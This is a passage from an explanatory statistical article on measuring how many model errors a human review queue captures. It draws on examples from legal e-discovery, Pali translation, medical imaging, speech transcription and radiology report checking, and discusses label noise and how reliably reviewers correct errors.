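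Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, audited language models' decisions this way. The models searched 7,509 public records for a particular type of fault in the software that runs AI systems, and rejected 6,729 of them. People later confirmed 264 faults among the records the models had kept. Two reviewers also checked a random 600 of the rejected records, without seeing the models' decisions, and found four faults. That implies the models missed about 45 faults (interval 14 to 111) and had a recall of 85% (interval 70% to 95%).

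The 600 records came in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one missed faults. If the researchers had stopped after the first batch, they would have estimated recall at 100%. They had set a target of showing that at least 95% of the rejections were correct, and they could have met it with up to 21 missed faults in the 600. But 21 would have implied about 235 missed faults in total and recall of 53%, so a target for the share of correct rejections can be easy to meet even when the models miss almost half of the cases they are meant to find.

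If a team uses the three errors to improve its risk score, it needs a new random sample to measure the new score, as with any test set.

### When the audit finds no errors

If the 300 checked outputs had contained no errors, the estimate of capture would have been 100%. The data would support a much weaker claim. With n checks and no errors, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

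For 300 checks this is 1.0%, or 89 errors among the 9,000. The team could say with 95% confidence that its queue had captured at least 40% of the errors. The two-sided interval used above would put the lower end at 35%. If 45 errors remained, capture would be 57%, and about 22% of audits of this size would find no errors.

Showing that capture is at least 80% would take far more work. The team would have to show that no more than 15 errors remain, which means checking about 1,500 of the 9,000 outputs without finding any errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing cases avoids checking on this scale if the guarantee has to hold wherever the errors are. The number of checks grows in proportion to the size of the unreviewed pool divided by the number of errors the team wants to rule out.

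For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used an automatic filter and then a language model to pick out 14,767 papers that introduced tests for language models. Wang checked 200 of the 980,323 papers that the filter had discarded and found none that belonged in the collection. In a simple random sample, that result would still allow about 14,600 missed papers, almost as many as the collection contains. Wang instead took 40 papers from each year, so this figure is only approximate, but Wang also warns that the check doesn't prove the omissions negligible.

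A sample can contain no errors even when the unchecked cases do. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) used a language model to screen papers and audited its rejections by the model's level of confidence. In a sample of 60 medium-confidence rejections, nine seemed possibly relevant, but a full reading ruled them all out. The researchers still checked the rest of the medium-confidence rejections and found 12 papers that belonged in the review. They accepted the high-confidence rejections after finding no relevant papers in a sample of 90, a result consistent with up to about 3.3% of that group being relevant.

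Webber points out that teams have an incentive to check less if they judge their own work by the estimate alone. If 90 errors remain among 9,000 outputs, a sample of 300 will miss them all about 5% of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss them all 74% of the time. Reporting the interval removes this incentive, because a sample of 30 with no errors still has an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate.

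### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have used such audits for years. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection too large to read, so it uses searches or a ranking to decide what to review. *Elusion* is the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which corresponds to the residual error rate. An elusion test estimates it from a random sample of the unreviewed documents.

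The law firm Sidley summarises a court-appointed special master's decision that describes the usual procedure. The sample, typically 1,000 to 2,400 documents, comes from the "null set", which contains the documents that no search term matched and those that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant. Including items that people have already dismissed would be useful in AI oversight too, because an audit of only the unreviewed outputs can't measure the errors that reviewers saw and passed.

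The upper figure of 2,400 comes from requiring a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the resulting "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who quote this margin would do better to state the sample size, because that is all the phrase means. The margin applies to the elusion rate, not to recall. In the example with 9,000 unreviewed outputs, 2 percentage points would be 180 errors, three times as many as the reviewers found.

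According to the ruling in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, published by FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two that it should have handed over. That elusion rate of 0.08% implies about 490 missed documents in the whole null set, with an exact interval from about 60 to 1,800. If the search had already found 5,000 relevant documents, recall would be about 91%, but if it had found only 500, recall would be about 50%.

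For the same reason, three misses can give a much more reassuring recall estimate than they did in the 10,000-case example. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a sample of 1,078 documents that contains three relevant ones. The interval for missed documents runs from 60 to 810, but recall is still between 83% and 99% because the review had already found roughly 4,000 relevant documents.

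A sample from the whole collection is less efficient for measuring what one method missed than a sample from only the unreviewed cases, because some of it falls among cases that people have already reviewed. It is convenient for comparing methods, because the same labels can be used for all of them. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-examine a comparison that a law firm made in this way. An expert read a random 1,000 of 45,004 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured on those 73 documents, recall was 88% (interval 78% to 94%) for a generative AI tool and 64% (interval 52% to 75%) for a process built on an older machine-learning tool.

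### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

An audit doesn't have to give every case the same chance of selection. A team may want to check more of the cases where it expects errors, and it can correct for this afterwards by counting each checked case as the inverse of its chance of selection. If case i had probability pᵢ of being checked, then

estimated capture = (sum of 1/pᵢ over errors found within the budget) / (sum of 1/pᵢ over all errors found).

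In the 10,000-case example, the reviewers were certain to check the top 1,000, so each of the 60 errors there counts as one. Each of the other cases had a 300/9,000, or 1 in 30, chance of being checked, so each of the three errors found among them counts as 30. The formula gives 60/(60 + 90), or 40%, as before.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tests software that removes clues to race from documents before prosecutors decide on charges. Short documents had a 3.84% chance of human review and long ones a 0.715% chance, so each short document in the sample represents 26 documents and each long one represents 140. Without these weights, the results would mostly describe short documents, even though most documents were long.

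A poor risk score does not bias this estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends sorting online comments into groups with a classifier and having people check a random sample from each. An inaccurate classifier makes the estimate less precise, but people still decide which comments break the rules, and the weights still correct for the sampling. Groups in which almost none or almost all of the comments break the rules need few checks, and mixed groups need more.

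The method requires a known chance of selection, above zero, for every case. Errors that customers happen to report can't go into the formula, because nobody knows how likely a customer was to notice each one. Large weights also add uncertainty. If the team put 200 of its 300 checks into the 2,000 riskiest unreviewed outputs and only 100 into the other 7,000, each error found in the second group would count as 70. Finding none there would still be consistent with about 200 errors in that group.

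### The Pali translation study

Metzger (2026) used this kind of weighting in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked the translations by a preliminary risk score and chose 3,000 to check: the 500 riskiest and 500 from each of five lower bands. Three stronger language models then labelled the errors by majority vote, with a published human translation for reference.

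| Band of the preliminary ranking | Translations | Checked | Weight of each | Major errors found | Estimated major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 17.6 | 23 | 405 |
| 20% to 40% | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 17 | 316 |
| 40% to 60% | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 7 | 130 |
| 60% to 80% | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 11 | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 18.6 | 9 | 167 |
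| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | | 207 | 1,363 |

Major errors made up 6.9% of the checked translations but an estimated 2.9% of the whole corpus (interval 2.3% to 3.5%). The earlier figure of 40.0% capture at a 20% budget comes from the top two rows, as (140 + 405)/1,363. The 23 errors in the second row account for most of that numerator. Treating each band as a simple random sample gives a rough interval of 30% to 50% for capture.

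Metzger then looked for a better score, and the best simple one gave a weight of 0.7 to the novelty of the Pali passage and 0.3 to the translation's distance from the other two models' translations of it. At a 20% budget, this score captured an estimated 60.6% of the major errors in the corpus, compared with 48.7% for novelty alone and 40.9% for distance alone. Some of the improvement may come from choosing and testing the weights on the same data. When Metzger chose them on some passages and tested them on others, capture averaged 54.9% and varied a good deal.

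The same novelty-and-peer score captured 71.0% of the major errors in the 3,000 checked translations at a 20% budget, without weighting. Precision at that budget was 24.5% in this sample and an estimated 8.9% in the corpus. The enriched sample's higher error rate explains much of the difference in precision, but not the higher capture. If errors had become more common while the score distributions of errors and correct outputs stayed the same, capture would have stayed the same or fallen.

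Capture was probably higher because of which errors entered the sample. Metzger checked all of the riskiest 500 translations but only about one in 18 of the others. The riskiest 500 therefore supplied 140 of the 207 major errors in the sample, or 68%, although they contain only about 10% of those in the corpus. The preliminary score that picked them also used novelty and distance from the other translations, so the sample over-represented errors that a score built from those two measures would find easily.

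### How the ceiling affected the human check

The strongest score in the study was the average rating from three language models, which rated each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing a human translation. At a 10% budget, it captured 81.6% of the major errors that the AI panel had labelled. A panel of weaker models, closer in ability to the translators, captured 61.4%. Metzger computed these scores only for the 3,000 checked translations, so the figures apply to the enriched sample and not the corpus.

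Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also personally labelled 500 of the 3,000. Against those labels, the strongest score captured 47.3% of the major errors at a 10% budget. This is much lower than the earlier figure, but the two figures have different maximum possible values.

| | AI panel's labels | Metzger's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 3,000 | 500 |
| Major errors | 207 (6.9%) | 91 (18.2%) |
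| AUROC | 0.970 | 0.924 |
| Capture at 10% (ceiling) | 81.6% (100%) | 47.3% (54.9%) |
| Precision at 10% | 56.3% | 86.0% |
| Capture at 20% (ceiling) | 94.7% (100%) | 73.6% (100%) |

A tenth of the 500 translations is 50, so even a perfect ranking would have captured only 50 of the 91 major errors, or 54.9%. The 50 translations that the score ranked first contained 43 major errors.

The ranking also got somewhat worse. AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.924, which a change in the error rate alone would not have caused. The normally distributed scores from the earlier worked example give a rough estimate of each change's effect on capture. With a 10% budget and an AUROC of 0.970, capture would be about 83% at an error rate of 6.9% and 53% at 18.2%. Lowering AUROC to 0.924 at the higher error rate would reduce capture further, to 47%. By this estimate, the higher error rate accounts for about 30 points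 of the fall and the worse ranking for only six.

At a 20% budget, the ceiling is 100% for both sets of labels, and the ordering matters more. By the same calculation, about 9 points of the fall come from the error rate and 12 from the ordering.

The 500 translations were not a random sample of the 3,000, so the drop in AUROC cannot be attributed entirely to human judgment being stricter or more accurate than the panel's. Metzger drew 300 of them from groups meant to test the score, such as errors ranked outside the top 20% or translations on which the stronger and weaker judges disagreed. This selection could lower AUROC even if Metzger and the panel had agreed on every label. Calculating AUROC with both sets of labels on the same 500 translations would separate the two effects.

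### Mistakes in the labels

The panel marked 117 of the 500 translations as major errors. Metzger agreed about 85 of them, called 26 minor errors and accepted six as valid. The panel missed only six of the 91 major errors Metzger identified, so its main fault was marking too many translations as major errors. When errors are rare, this can badly distort a capture curve.

In the earlier set of 2,000 cases, ten false errors made a capture of 70% look like 40%. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the false errors would increase along with the true ones. If 10,000 outputs contain 100 true errors, 70 of them in the top 1,000, and labellers mark a random 1% of the correct outputs as errors, they add 99 false errors, about nine of them in the top 1,000. Measured capture is then (70 + 9)/(100 + 99), again about 40%. But if 10% of outputs were wrong, the same rate of labelling mistakes would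 make a true capture of 70% look like 64%.

Labelling mistakes that are not random can instead raise measured capture. If all 99 false errors were in the top 1,000, measured capture would be 169/199, or 85%. This could happen if the labeller tends to mistake for errors the same kinds of correct cases that the risk score ranks highly. In the Pali study, the same three models labelled the errors and produced the strongest score, so shared mistakes may explain part of the agreement between the labels and that score.

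Missed errors distort the capture estimate less if labellers miss them at the same rate in all cases, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. The estimate still becomes less certain, and the residual error rate looks lower than it is. The distortion is greater if labellers read the flagged cases carefully and skim the rest, because the audit then finds too few errors and capture looks too high.

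False errors, which are correct outputs marked as wrong, are a particular danger in an audit of unreviewed cases. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs, they will mark about three in a sample of 300, which is as many errors as the audit in the first example found. Those three could all be false, in which case the queue might have contained every error the model made. A second person can quickly recheck three cases.

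Overlooked errors are harder to handle, because they could be anywhere among the other 297. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a team can allow for them if it knows the smallest share of errors its auditors would notice. It divides the upper limit on the error rate by that share. If auditors notice at least 80% of errors, the upper limit of 2.89% becomes 3.6%, and the lowest plausible capture falls from 19% to 16%.

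Reasonable people sometimes disagree about what counts as an error, and rechecking won't settle it. In the legal comparison, Cormack and Grossman found that the ordinary reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, while the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. The older tool's recall of 64% included only documents that the reviewers had also accepted. Counting everything the tool selected raised its recall to 97%, but those selections made up about three-quarters of the collection. The generative AI tool's recall of 88% already counted everything it selected, and counting only the documents that the reviewers had also accepted lowered it to 59.5%.

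## Reading reported capture and enrichment in medical studies

Medical papers rarely print a full error-capture curve, but many give enough counts to calculate capture, enrichment and the residual error rate. The results sometimes differ from the headline figures because those figures use a different denominator. The studies below are all retrospective. Researchers ran a model on stored scans, recordings or reports and compared its output with a human answer.

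### A single threshold for brain-tumour images

Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a model that sorts MRI images into three types of tumour and "no tumour". It was wrong on 34 of 1,000 test images. A simple rule withheld an answer if the model's confidence was below 0.6 or if its entropy over the four classes was above 1.0. The rule withheld 18 answers, and 12 of them were wrong. A reader can work out the rest:

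- The review budget is 18/1,000, or 1.80%.
- Capture is 12/34, or 35.3%.
- Precision is 12/18, or 66.7%.
- The base error rate is 34/1,000, or 3.40%, and the residual error rate is 22/982, or 2.24%.

Alshamlan reports that the withheld answers were "enriched" for errors by a factor of about 30. That is 66.7% divided by 2.24%, so it compares the withheld answers with the ones the model issued. Enrichment as defined at the start compares them with all answers, and is 66.7% divided by 3.40%, or 19.6. Alshamlan's tables list that figure too, as "precision lift". The two ratios are connected by

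ratio to the issued answers = E(b) × (1 − b)/(1 − C).

Both figures are legitimate. The 19.6 compares the rule with withholding 18 answers at random, which would catch 0.6 errors on average instead of 12. Epidemiologists call the 29.8, which rounds to 30, a risk ratio. A doctor can use it to see how many times as often a withheld answer is wrong as an issued one. The same four counts also give an odds ratio of 87.3, which is (12/6)/(22/960). Using one of these ratios in a formula meant for another gives wrong results. For example, multiplying 30 by the budget of 1.80% would give a capture of 54% of the errors, when the rule caught 35%.

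At an error rate of 3.40%, enrichment over the base rate cannot exceed 1/0.034, or 29.4, so a reported 29.8 must be a different ratio. The ratio of the error rate among reviewed answers to that among issued answers can be higher, because it grows without limit as the error rate among issued answers approaches zero.

Alshamlan had to infer the denominators from the surviving records, which gave an accuracy of 96.6% before the rule, 96.0% after it, and 1.8% of answers withheld as doubtful. Alshamlan concludes that the 96.0% must be 960 correct answers out of all 1,000, with every withheld answer counted as not correct. If it were the accuracy among the 982 issued answers, about 943 of those would be correct, and the other 23 of the 966 originally correct answers would have to be among the 18 withheld, which is impossible. The accuracy among issued answers is therefore 960/982, or 97.8%, which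 is higher than before the rule.

A perfect rule would have withheld 18 errors and left a residual error rate of 1.63%. Alshamlan calculated that the real rule achieved 65.5% of the reduction possible at this budget. This figure describes the rule's quality more fairly than either 20 or 30, although its bootstrap interval runs from 42% to 88%. The Wilson interval for capture runs from 21% to 52%, which corresponds to an enrichment of about 12 to 29.

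These intervals assume that nobody used the test images to choose the thresholds, but the records don't show which images Alshamlan used. They also assume that the images are independent, but several may come from the same patient, and the dataset doesn't identify patients. The 34 errors weren't equally serious. In 33, the model confused one tumour type with another, and in one it labelled a tumour "no tumour". Nobody can tell whether the rule withheld that error, because the predictions for individual images are lost.

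### Why one threshold does not give a curve

The rule gives one point, at a budget of 1.80% and a capture of 35.3%. It divides the images into two groups and leaves their order within each group unknown. Alshamlan shows that the AUROC of the underlying score could be anything from 0.351 to 0.996.

The worst ranking starts with the six correct answers that the rule withheld, followed by the 12 errors, then all 960 correct answers that the model issued, and then the other 22 errors. The best ranking starts with the 12 errors, followed by the six correct answers, the other 22 errors and the 960 correct answers. Both rankings send the same 18 images to review, but if 5% of the images were reviewed, the worst ranking would capture 35% of the errors and the best would capture all of them.

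The bad ranking is implausible, since a score that finds 12 errors in its top 18 cases is unlikely to rank all the remaining errors last. But the records don't show where the real ranking falls between the two extremes. Drawing the curve would require each image's probabilities and a rule for combining confidence and entropy into one ranking.

### Rebuilding a curve from risk bands

A study that reports several bands of risk gives several points on the curve. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, ran eight speech-recognition systems on 50 clips from medical teaching videos, a little over eight hours of speech. They aligned the transcripts word by word and took the majority's choice at each position. They scored risk by how many systems agreed with that choice, with fewer meaning higher risk. A person then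 corrected the transcripts, which showed where the majority was wrong.

The first three columns of the table come from the study. The fourth is the share of words multiplied by the error rate, and the last is that product divided by the fourth column's total of 6.44.

| Systems that agree | Share of words | Error rate | Errors per 100 words of transcript | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
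| 0 to 3 | 2.8% | 56.3% | 1.58 | 24% |
| 4 to 6 | 25.8% | 17.2% | 4.44 | 69% |
| 7 or 8 | 71.5% | 0.6% | 0.43 | 7% |

Reviewing the top band covers 2.8% of the words and captures about 24% of the errors, an enrichment of nearly 9. Adding the middle band raises the share of words reviewed to 28.6% and capture to about 93%, and enrichment falls to 3.3. As a check, the total was 4,914 errors in 76,736 words, or 6.40 per 100, so rounding in the published figures has had little effect.

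Straight lines between these points would show the capture expected if reviewers picked words at random within each band. At a budget of 18.1%, the line gives a capture of about 65%. Five or fewer systems agreed on 18.1% of the words, and Karbalaie and colleagues report that reviewing those words captures 81.9% of the errors. The middle band's error rate of 17.2% is an average across two groups. The published points imply that the majority was wrong on about 24% of words where four or five systems agreed, but on only 7% where six did.

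That 7% is barely above the overall error rate of 6.4%. A team that extends its review from five agreeing systems to six reads another tenth of the transcript and finds errors there about as often as it would in randomly chosen words. The cumulative enrichment of 3.3 doesn't show this, just as the cumulative figures didn't in the earlier direct-marketing and idiom examples.

All eight systems agreed on the wrong word in 78 places. These errors make up 1.6% of the total, and only a threshold that sends everything to review would catch them.

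The study reports that its top two bands captured 93.7% of the 4,914 errors, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.7 points either way. That margin is far too narrow, because the words come from only 50 clips with one speaker each, and a mumbled phrase or an unfamiliar drug name can produce a run of errors. Each clip has about 98 errors on average. If only 5% of the variation lay between clips, the formula for cases that share a source implies that the 4,914 errors would carry as much information as about 840 independent ones. The 5% is a guess, but the clips did differ: the top band held 0.3% of the words in one clip and 11.4% in another. Resampling whole clips would give a proper interval, but Karbalaie and colleagues leave that analysis to later work.

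The labels are a bigger worry, because one biomedical engineer corrected all the transcripts, with no second person to compare against, and consulted the majority's version to check for omissions. If that nudged the engineer towards the majority's wording, some errors on which the systems agreed would remain in the corrected transcripts and go uncounted, and capture would look too high.

The curve is also specific to the majority transcript, which wasn't the best available. The majority transcript matched the human version on 93.1% of words on average, while a single system's transcript matched on 94.8%. A team that switched to the better transcript would have fewer errors to find and need to redraw the curve.

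### Errors that come in sizes

Models that estimate a quantity are nearly always a little off. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, studied two models, EchoNet and PanEcho, that use ultrasound videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The data covered 1,353 examinations of 1,208 patients at one Boston hospital. Kabra and colleagues trained another model to predict how many percentage points each estimate would be off, taking the hospital's measurement as correct, and tested it on a fifth of the data.

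The reported results are mean errors among the examinations kept, which form a risk-coverage curve. For EchoNet with the best-performing predictor, the mean error was 3.93 points for the safest 20% of examinations, 5.17 for the safest 50% and 5.62 for the safest 90%. These averages imply a mean error of about 6.0 points for the 30% of examinations after the safest fifth, and about 6.2 for the 40% after that. So the predictor picked out a group of good estimates but barely separated the next two groups from each other.

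The mean error fell from 6.08 points with nothing withheld to 5.62 at 90% coverage, but the two figures come from different estimates. The 6.08 uses the average over all of an examination's videos, and the 5.62 uses the one video with the lowest predicted error. Some of the improvement may come from choosing a better video, and a comparison that used the same type of estimate at both coverage levels would separate this from the effect of withholding cases.

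None of these figures is a capture rate. Capture needs a yes-or-no definition of an error, so someone has to choose a tolerance t and count a case as an error if

|estimate − reference| > t.

The choice can change which score looks better. In an invented example, the estimates for ten examinations are off by 14, 8, 7, 6, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 points, and only two examinations can be reviewed. Score A selects the examination with the 14-point error and one of those with a 6-point error. Score B selects the two with errors of 8 and 7 points.

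| Tolerance | Errors | Capture, score A | Capture, score B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6.5 points | 3 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 points | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The estimates and queues are the same in every row. With a tolerance of 5 points, the scores tie. At 6.5, B finds twice as many errors as A, and at 10, only A finds any. A researcher who chose the tolerance after seeing this table could make either score look better.

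Measuring the share of the total error that the queue contains avoids the need for a tolerance. Here the errors add up to 55 points, of which A's queue contains 20 (36%) and B's contains 15 (27%). This measure treats one miss of 14 points as equal to seven misses of 2, which is hard to defend if small misses never change a patient's treatment.

A sensible tolerance depends on how well people measure the same thing. *Clinical implications of the universal definition* puts the variability between observers who measure ejection fraction by ultrasound at 6% to 13%. With a tolerance of two points, most of the counted model errors would therefore be ordinary disagreement. Doctors also use treatment categories for ejection fractions below 40%, from 40% to 50%, and above 50%, so estimating 42% when the true value is 38% could matter more than estimating 70% when it is 62%. An error could also reasonably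 be defined as a wrong category, which would produce a different curve.

Readers can't calculate capture at any of these tolerances from the published averages, because a mean error of 5 points could come from estimates that are all off by 5, or from a set in which half are exact and half are off by 10. Kabra and colleagues do report that a hospital could keep 43% of examinations, with an interval from 26% to 89%, while holding EchoNet's mean error to 5 points.

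### Report checkers and the error rate

Several research groups have built language-model tools that check radiology reports for errors, such as a fracture that the findings place on the left and the conclusion on the right. These tools look for errors in the report's text, mostly made by the people who wrote it, and don't measure the errors of a diagnostic model. They usually flag a report or leave it alone rather than ranking reports, which gives only one point on the capture curve. They are useful here because researchers have tested them at very different error rates.

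Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, guided language models through a radiologist's checks in six steps. The best model, GPT-4o, reached a precision of 94% on 1,200 reports. The sample was enriched (in the other common sense of the word), with errors in 900 of the reports, so flagging every report would already give a precision of 75%.

The same researchers then calculated what might happen at ordinary error rates. They assumed a checker that flags 75% of the reports with errors and 9% of those without. Its precision would be 67.6% if 20% of reports contained errors, and 14.5% if 2% did. As in the earlier example with three error rates, enrichment rises as precision falls, here from 3.4 to 7.3. Capture is assumed to be 75% in both cases, so the number of reports with missed errors falls from 50 to 5 per 1,000. The checker would therefore seem worse to users at a hospital with careful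 radiologists, because most of its flags would be false, even though fewer errors would remain there.

Tests on real reports partly support this. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) describes a trial on 1,000 hospital reports with no planted errors. A single prompt flagged 191 reports, of which 12 contained a real error (a precision of 6.3%). A three-step version that rechecked its own findings flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained a real error, raising precision to 15.9% (interval 9.0% to 25.2%). The paper also cites an earlier test of GPT-4 on 10,000 real reports, in which precision was 6%.

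The three-step version clearly wastes less of the reviewers' time, but its capture is unknown because reviewers checked only the flagged reports. If the other 912 contained no errors, capture would be 100% and enrichment would be 11.4, the maximum when 8.8% of reports are reviewed. If they contained another 14, both figures would be halved. The paper's statement that precision improved without compromising error detection is based on finding 14 errors instead of 12, when the total number of errors is unknown.

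Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, found a much smaller drop in precision, from 64.4% on 200 reports, half of them with planted errors, to 56.5% on 800 real ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the instructions for the real reports included six worked examples and those for the first test didn't. The real reports were also drafts that no senior doctor had yet verified, so errors were probably more common than in finished reports. The checker found 117 errors in the 800 drafts, but it may have missed others.

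Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, show that precision can be high even when errors are rare. Two senior radiologists labelled all 95,582 reports from one Chinese hospital, and 4.6% contained an error. The language model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and its precision was 90%. Enrichment was therefore about 19, close to the ceiling of 21.6.

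Wang and colleagues report a specificity (the share of correct reports left unflagged) of 0.99 and a precision of 90%. With an error rate of 4.6%, a specificity of exactly 0.99 would give a precision of 83%. Rounding explains the difference, because a specificity of 0.985 also rounds to 0.99 and gives 76%, while 0.9947 gives the reported 90%. When errors are rare, two decimal places of specificity are too few to work out precision.

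Studies also define errors differently. Wang and colleagues include typing mistakes and misnumbered conclusions, which a language model can spot easily. The multipass study counted flags for typing mistakes as false alarms, and it excluded reports that doctors had already marked as erroneous. *RadCLARE* describes a checker for Chinese reports with a precision of 88.3%. Its evaluators found 506 errors in 1,000 randomly selected reports. Radiologists in one country are unlikely to make ten times as many errors as those in another, so much of the difference in error rates probably comes from the definitions. Precision also depends on how errors are defined.

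### Other patients and other hospitals

A retrospective study can show exactly where a model's errors fell among the recorded cases, and its confidence intervals extend that result to further cases of the same kind. The intervals do not account for the possibility that next year's patients, or patients at another hospital, differ from those in the study.

The echocardiography study shows how results might differ between hospitals. Doctors sometimes inject a contrast agent to make the heart easier to see. EchoNet's training data included no videos made with contrast, and its mean error on such videos was 14.8 points, compared with 6.6 overall. Its estimates for them tended to fall between 50% and 70% whatever the true value. About half of the examinations with contrast videos were of patients with obesity, compared with 29% of the others. A hospital that uses contrast more often would therefore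 have a higher error rate and a different mix of patients in its review queue. The error predictor might still work, since it was trained on the study hospital's past errors, but a hospital with different equipment and practices would need to train and test its own.

A fixed confidence threshold can also send a different share of answers to review at a new hospital. If the hospital's scanner produced noisier images, the brain-tumour rule might withhold 10% of answers instead of 1.8%, and the reviewers might not have time to check them. Fixing the share reviewed would limit their workload, but the confidence threshold would shift, and so would the residual error rate. Either way, the original capture figure would no longer apply to the answers under review.

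Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on 44,839 reports from a second hospital. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the same thing as capture) and specificity, was 0.94 there, while sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99 at the first hospital. An average of 0.94 is still good, but it could mean very different workloads for reviewers. If 4.6% of the second hospital's reports contained errors, a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.99 would give a precision of 81%. Swapping the two values would give a precision of 30% and about three times as many flagged reports to review.

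## From errors captured to errors corrected

Capture counts the errors that land in the review queue, but a reviewer can look at an error and leave it in place. Reviewers can also change an answer that was right. The effect of review on the number of errors is

net gain = (captured errors × share corrected) − (reviewed correct cases × share wrongly changed).

In the earlier 10,000-case example, the 500 reviewed cases contain 40 errors. Reviewers who correct 80% of them fix 32. If they also wrongly change 7% of the 460 correct outputs, they add about 32 new errors, which cancels the gain.

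Suppose reviewers correct a share r of the errors they read and wrongly change a share w of the correct cases they read. Review lowers the number of errors only if precision is above w/(r + w), so the smaller the share of errors in the queue, the smaller w must be. For the normally distributed scores used earlier, with a 10% budget and r at 80%, review stops reducing errors once w reaches about 6% if the model is wrong 1% of the time, or 37% if it is wrong 5% of the time. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, five of every six cases in the queue are errors, so review would reduce errors even if reviewers wrongly changed every correct case they read.

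### How many errors reviewers correct

A French study of cancer diagnosis reports enough counts to calculate both shares. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists diagnose 115 slides of larynx tissue, once with an AI model's prediction and once without. The model missed the cancer on six of the 39 slides that showed invasive carcinoma, so the eight pathologists made 48 assisted readings of those six slides. They corrected the model in 29 of these readings (60%) and missed the carcinoma in the other 19. They also overruled the model in about 16 of the 264 readings where it had correctly found carcinoma (6%). Their review therefore reduced the number of missed carcinomas from 48 to about 35.

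The screen had marked all six of the model's misses as low-confidence, so the pathologists had a warning each time. In five of the 19 uncorrected readings, the pathologist had found the carcinoma when working without the AI.

The model was wrong in 15% of these carcinoma readings. In the 500-case queue, where 8% of cases are errors, reviewers who fixed and introduced errors at the same rates would fix 24 errors and create 28. This is only an illustration, because reviewers would probably behave differently with a different mix of cases, but it shows how reviewers who help in one queue could do slight harm in another.

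In other studies, reviewers noticed a smaller share of errors. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors in a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They didn't always act on the problems they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so the revisions had little to do with whether the AI had made a mistake.

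### Looking for rare errors

Both shares can vary for the same reviewer. Psychologists have known for two decades that people searching images for a target miss a larger fraction of targets when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners and describes it as hard to reduce.

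In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in that condition, since a majority vote can't help much if most voters miss the target.

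Ranking raises the error rate in the queue, from 1% to 8% in the running example, which might help reviewers stay alert. Nobody in these studies tested this for AI outputs, and 8% is still in the range where people searching images miss many targets. Reviewers will probably miss the largest share of errors when auditing the unreviewed cases, where errors are rarest, and the errors they miss there inflate the capture estimate.

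*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment that tried seven remedies. The only one that improved detection was mixing in bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms. A team that plants known errors in its queue might therefore raise both r and w, and would need to measure both.

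AI reviewers can also check less when they are told to expect fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a model checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the writer's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

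### Asking a second model

Teams often send uncertain cases to another model because it is cheaper than a person. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) tested this on news articles. A classifier decided whether each article was negative, neutral or positive about a named person or organisation, and the researchers selected the 10% of decisions with the lowest confidence. In four collections, the error rate among those decisions was 2.1 to 4.4 times the overall rate, so the selected decisions contained a disproportionate share of the errors in each collection.

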